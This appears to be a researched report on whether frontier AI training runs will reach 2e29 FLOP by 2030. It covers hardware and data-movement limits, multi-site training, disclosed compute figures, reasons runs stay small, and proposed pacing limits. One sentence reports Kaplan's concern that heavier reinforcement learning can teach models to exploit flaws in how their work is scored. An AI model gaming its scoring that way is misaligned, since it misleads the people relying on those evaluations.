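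The 2e28 threshold is a tenth of Epoch AI's headline figure. Epoch AI acknowledged in a note that it expected memory to limit runs on current hardware before latency did, but it did not model this. The gap between the two figures is smaller than it appears, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed shorter runs. In their simplified formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of its length, so six months instead of three would raise the threshold to about 8e28 FLOP, and nine months to almost 2e29. Developers can also go past the threshold by accepting lower efficiency. Their paper suggests that doubling the number of chips beyond that point would still make a run 60% to 70% faster.

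Batch size has an even larger effect. The formula gives

largest efficient run ∝ (batch size ÷ layers)² ÷ sparsity

where sparsity is the ratio of all parameters to those in use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers for a model with no sparsity. V4-Pro has far larger batches, 61 layers and a sparsity of about 33. Those values would raise the threshold about 45-fold, to roughly 9e29 FLOP. This is only a rough guide, since the formula could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A separate estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* points the same way. Using newer research on how batch sizes can grow with the amount of data, it moved the threshold from 2e28 to about 3e30.

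Hardware has improved too. An H100 server links eight chips through NVLink, Nvidia's fast short-range connection, while the newer GB200 NVL72 rack links 72. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that linking every H100 in a cluster at NVLink speed would raise the threshold to 4e29 FLOP, so the new racks should provide part of that gain. However, each of their chips is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 and must receive data faster to avoid sitting idle. The H100 had a lower threshold than the older A100 for the same reason.

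The larger groups help less with latency. By the report's formula for delays between servers, moving from groups of 8 chips to groups of 72 cuts the delay per multiplication from 50 microseconds to about 42.

These estimates remain largely theoretical. Colossus 2, the largest campus in late 2026, could complete only about 1e28 FLOP in 100 days, so developers have had little chance to test how efficiency changes above 2e28 FLOP.

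### Training across several sites

Data centers that share a training run have to communicate throughout it. Usually, each site processes part of every batch. The sites then combine their calculated changes to the parameters before starting the next batch.

Distance alone is not a serious obstacle. Epoch AI imagined an 11,000 km loop of fiber connecting the main US data center regions. Signals would take about 110 milliseconds to go around it twice, which would allow 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60-million-token batches, that would be enough for a training run of 6e31 FLOP.

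The links' bandwidth matters more. One leading network switch of 2024 could handle 51.2 terabits per second (Tbps). Sending the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters through it would take about five seconds per batch, which would limit a 300-day run to 3e28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected switches to become faster and developers to use many of them for each connection. It projected links of 4,000 to 20,000 Tbps by 2030, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

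In 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described a more detailed design, a 10 GW network of 23 sites near gas plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fiber. It would complete 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days using the hardware of the time. The links would carry 6 Pbps, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the communication network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

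In this design, each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process and exchanging updates between sites takes 0.22 seconds, so communication would lengthen the run by at most 5%. This estimate assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, nearly 12 times the size of V4-Pro's. Epoch AI extrapolated that size from smaller experiments. With V4-Pro's batches, processing would take about 0.4 seconds, and the same exchange could lengthen the run by about half. Developers could avoid much of that delay by sending some updates while the chips are still working, or by paying for faster links.

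The design also assumes 2,000 trillion training tokens, which is four times the estimated text on the web, even though the run would use only a quarter of 2e29 FLOP. On these assumptions, finding enough useful data looks harder than connecting the sites.

By 2025, developers had taken only modest steps toward training across distant sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has said it wants to connect its AI data centers in different regions for large training runs. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can before they take on the extra engineering and permits a wider network requires. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data may make training across distant sites easier, because separate sites can generate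 answers without exchanging updates after every batch.

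## Have training runs grown as projected?

The largest known training run was ahead of Epoch AI's projection in 2025, but runs appear to have fallen behind it since. No developer has published a figure for 2026 that reaches the projected size, and most of Anthropic's models that year were well below it. Developers already have enough chips for much larger runs, but they have used most of their computing time for other work. Better algorithms have let them improve their models anyway.

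### The projection and the known runs

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8e25 FLOP in 2024. Multiplying by 4.1 each year gives the size that the largest run should reach by the middle of each later year, in FLOP:

| 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8e25 | 1.6e26 | 6.4e26 | 2.6e27 | 1.1e28 | 4.4e28 | 1.8e29 |

The projection reaches about 1.1e27 FLOP by early December 2026. The Llama figure covers only pretraining, so newer models look slightly further ahead than they are when their estimates also count reinforcement learning.

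xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was well ahead of the projection. Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 5e26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, which is three times the projection for mid-2025 and matches the projection for about May 2026. xAI published no total, so Epoch AI relied on indirect evidence, but its estimate would have to be three times too high for Grok 4 to fall below the projection.

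OpenAI has not published compute figures for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, both released in 2025. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, though later and more capable, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had applied more reinforcement learning to a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train. According to 机器之心's Chinese news report on the disclosure, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), many had taken much less, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. California and New York both use 1e26 FLOP as a threshold for regulating frontier models, which helps explain why McCandlish chose that number.

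The projection passed 1e26 FLOP in spring 2025 and was more than six times that by mid-2026. Colossus 2, the largest AI campus, could perform 1e26 FLOP in about a day.

The figure apparently includes reinforcement learning. McCandlish clarified this on social media, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The figure may not include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, because the statement concerns individual training runs.

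The disclosure does not show how large Anthropic's biggest run was. It applies only to "most" released models, and the most likely exceptions are the largest ones, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. It also excludes unreleased models, of which Anthropic had three between August and November 2026. The newest of these scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, assumed in calculations that Fable 5 took about 3e26 FLOP, roughly half the projection for mid-2026, and guessed that Anthropic's next pretraining run would take about 1.5e27. That would be close to the projection if the run finished in spring 2027. Before the disclosure, the guess for a model of that generation had been 6e27. These guesses depend on assumptions about model size, numerical precision and the cost of serving customers, and Nesov had just halved an estimate of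 the hardware behind an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.

The table below shows how fast the compute used in the largest training run would have to grow from several starting points to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

| Starting point | Size (FLOP) | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models, end of 2026 | 1e26 | 6.7-fold |
| Guess for Fable 5, end of 2026 | 3e26 | 5.1-fold |
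| Grok 4, if still the largest at the end of 2026 | 5e26 | 4.5-fold |
| Guess for Anthropic's next model, April 2027 | 1.5e27 | 3.7-fold |

A single large run could therefore bring growth back in line with the projection, and a developer may already have completed one without disclosing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Larger runs could explain the faster decline, but so could better methods.

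### Why runs are smaller than supply allows

OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, based on the power figures given earlier. At 40% utilization and in 8-bit arithmetic, they could complete

1.7 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 100 days ≈ 1.2e28 FLOP

If OpenAI put 80% of the chips into one run, as Epoch AI assumed a leading developer could, the run would reach about 9e27 FLOP in 100 days, more than eight times the current projection. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 4% of the chips for the same period.

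Published allocations suggest that final training runs get a small share of compute. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, and final runs accounted for about 10% of its research compute spending in 2024. If both shares held in the same year, final runs would get around 5% of the total. A company could still put most of its chips into one run for a short period, but developers have evidently found other uses for the hardware more valuable.

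Experiments are one of those uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a model in which progress in AI software depends on both research labor and the compute available to test ideas:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling research compute speeds up progress by 37% even if labor stays the same. When AI tools let researchers produce more ideas, a company also has reason to buy more compute to test them. METR had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. Tadepalli argued that the share falls below half once the extra research compute is counted separately. The model's exponents are assumptions, but the argument explains why a company might prefer thousands of small experiments to one enormous training run.

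Reinforcement learning has also offered a better return than larger pretraining runs. Kaplan's article included scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127, and GPT-4.5, which had a much lower pretraining loss, scored 137. The reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 142.5 after further training, and its successor o3 reached 149. Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140.5 over three versions with almost no change in pretraining loss.

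These gains also took compute, but apparently much less than a larger pretraining run would have. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the previous two. The growth sped up in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Competition also discourages training runs as long as the nine months Epoch AI allowed for. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

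Developers may also be resuming pretraining on existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. Nesov inferred from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic both do this. If so, the size of a run is harder to define, because a model's total compute accumulates over several releases.

### Deliberate delay

Safety has recently become another reason for postponing runs. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. It wanted time to better secure the model's weights (its parameters) and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

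A six-week delay has little effect on the 2030 projection, because at 4.1-fold growth a year, the trend rises by about 18% in six weeks. Repeated delays, or limits that several companies adopted, would matter more.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. A developer would cross each limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This would restrain pretraining directly, but better algorithms also lower the loss, so a company could reach a limit without a larger run. Kaplan objected that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also feared that developers would respond to such limits with more intensive reinforcement learning, which can teach models to exploit flaws in how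 their work is scored.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies use at most 15% of their compute to make their models more capable. If this cap applied throughout a training run, a developer with a third of the world's AI chips could put only about 5% of the world total into that run, compared with the 26% that Epoch AI assumed. Reaching 2e29 FLOP would then take more than five times as many chips worldwide.

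### Investment and demand

A three-month training run of 2e29 FLOP would need about $200 billion worth of chips. Epoch AI named developments that might persuade investors to pay for them, including a model such as GPT-5 earning more than $20 billion in its first year and AI agents that could work independently.

The revenue sign has very probably appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said that annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. OpenAI does not report revenue by model, and it released newer models before GPT-5's first year was over, so outsiders cannot attribute the whole amount to GPT-5. The company's total is probably more useful to an investor deciding whether to pay for more chips.

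Agents have also become useful enough that running them competes with training for chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described OpenAI's rapidly rising spending on AI coding for its own staff. The same newsletter estimated that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

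Investment in AI has been on the scale that Epoch AI considered plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes capital spending on AI as approaching $1 trillion, so a $200 billion cluster would be about a fifth of the total. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

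This spending buys chips that developers can use for many purposes. If the chips last four years, a three-month training run uses about 6% of their working life, or roughly $12 billion of a $200 billion cluster. A developer that already owned the cluster might therefore be able to justify the run, even if the run alone could never repay the cluster's full cost. But a company with good reasons to build the cluster could still decide that serving customers or running experiments was a better use of those three months.

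### Does a leap in ability need the compute?

Another advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 may not need another 10,000-fold increase in compute, because better algorithms could provide much of the improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed a way to compare models that had taken different tests, and estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match a given model to about a sixth each year.

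About four years of algorithmic progress also separated GPT-2 from GPT-4. If efficiency rose sixfold a year throughout, algorithms contributed a factor of about 1,500 on top of the difference in compute. By this rough calculation, the full leap was equivalent to a 15-million-fold increase in compute.

A model trained with 1e26 FLOP at the end of 2026 would have five times GPT-4's compute, and algorithmic progress since GPT-4 would make that compute about 800 times as effective. Together these give a 4,000-fold increase, about half the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate and runs never grew beyond 1e26 FLOP, models would match the full leap around mid-2031. If algorithms improved only threefold a year between GPT-2 and GPT-4, that leap was smaller, and models would match it around the end of 2029.

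These dates are only illustrative, because a single efficiency figure cannot capture abilities as different as writing and mathematics, and some algorithms may work best at large scale. Developers also need compute for the experiments that find better algorithms, so progress might slow if the total supply of compute stopped growing. Still, the calculation gives reason to doubt that an advance of this size requires a 2e29 FLOP run.

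*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, guesses that algorithms account for around 60% or 80% of AI progress. The lower figure is close to what growth rates imply: if efficiency grows sixfold a year and training compute fourfold, algorithms contribute about 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Their share is larger if training compute grows more slowly. Kaplan has gone further, suggesting that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run larger than 1e26 FLOP, even if it placed no limits on its research.

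Epoch AI still expected much larger training runs in 2025, when its report *AI in 2030* forecast that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models at the time. That is almost exactly fourfold growth a year for five years. Starting from Grok 4, it would mean a run of 5e29 FLOP, more than twice the 2024 report's figure. If no run since Grok 4 has been larger, reaching that size by 2030 would now require average growth of about 5.5-fold a year. The report's summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, called continued scaling likely, despite the unprecedented infrastructure it would require.

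Epoch AI was more cautious about the later years in its 2026 analysis of who uses AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Once the leading developers use most of it, their growth will depend on how quickly manufacturers can produce more chips. Epoch AI warned that this could slow AI progress unless the overall buildout accelerates.
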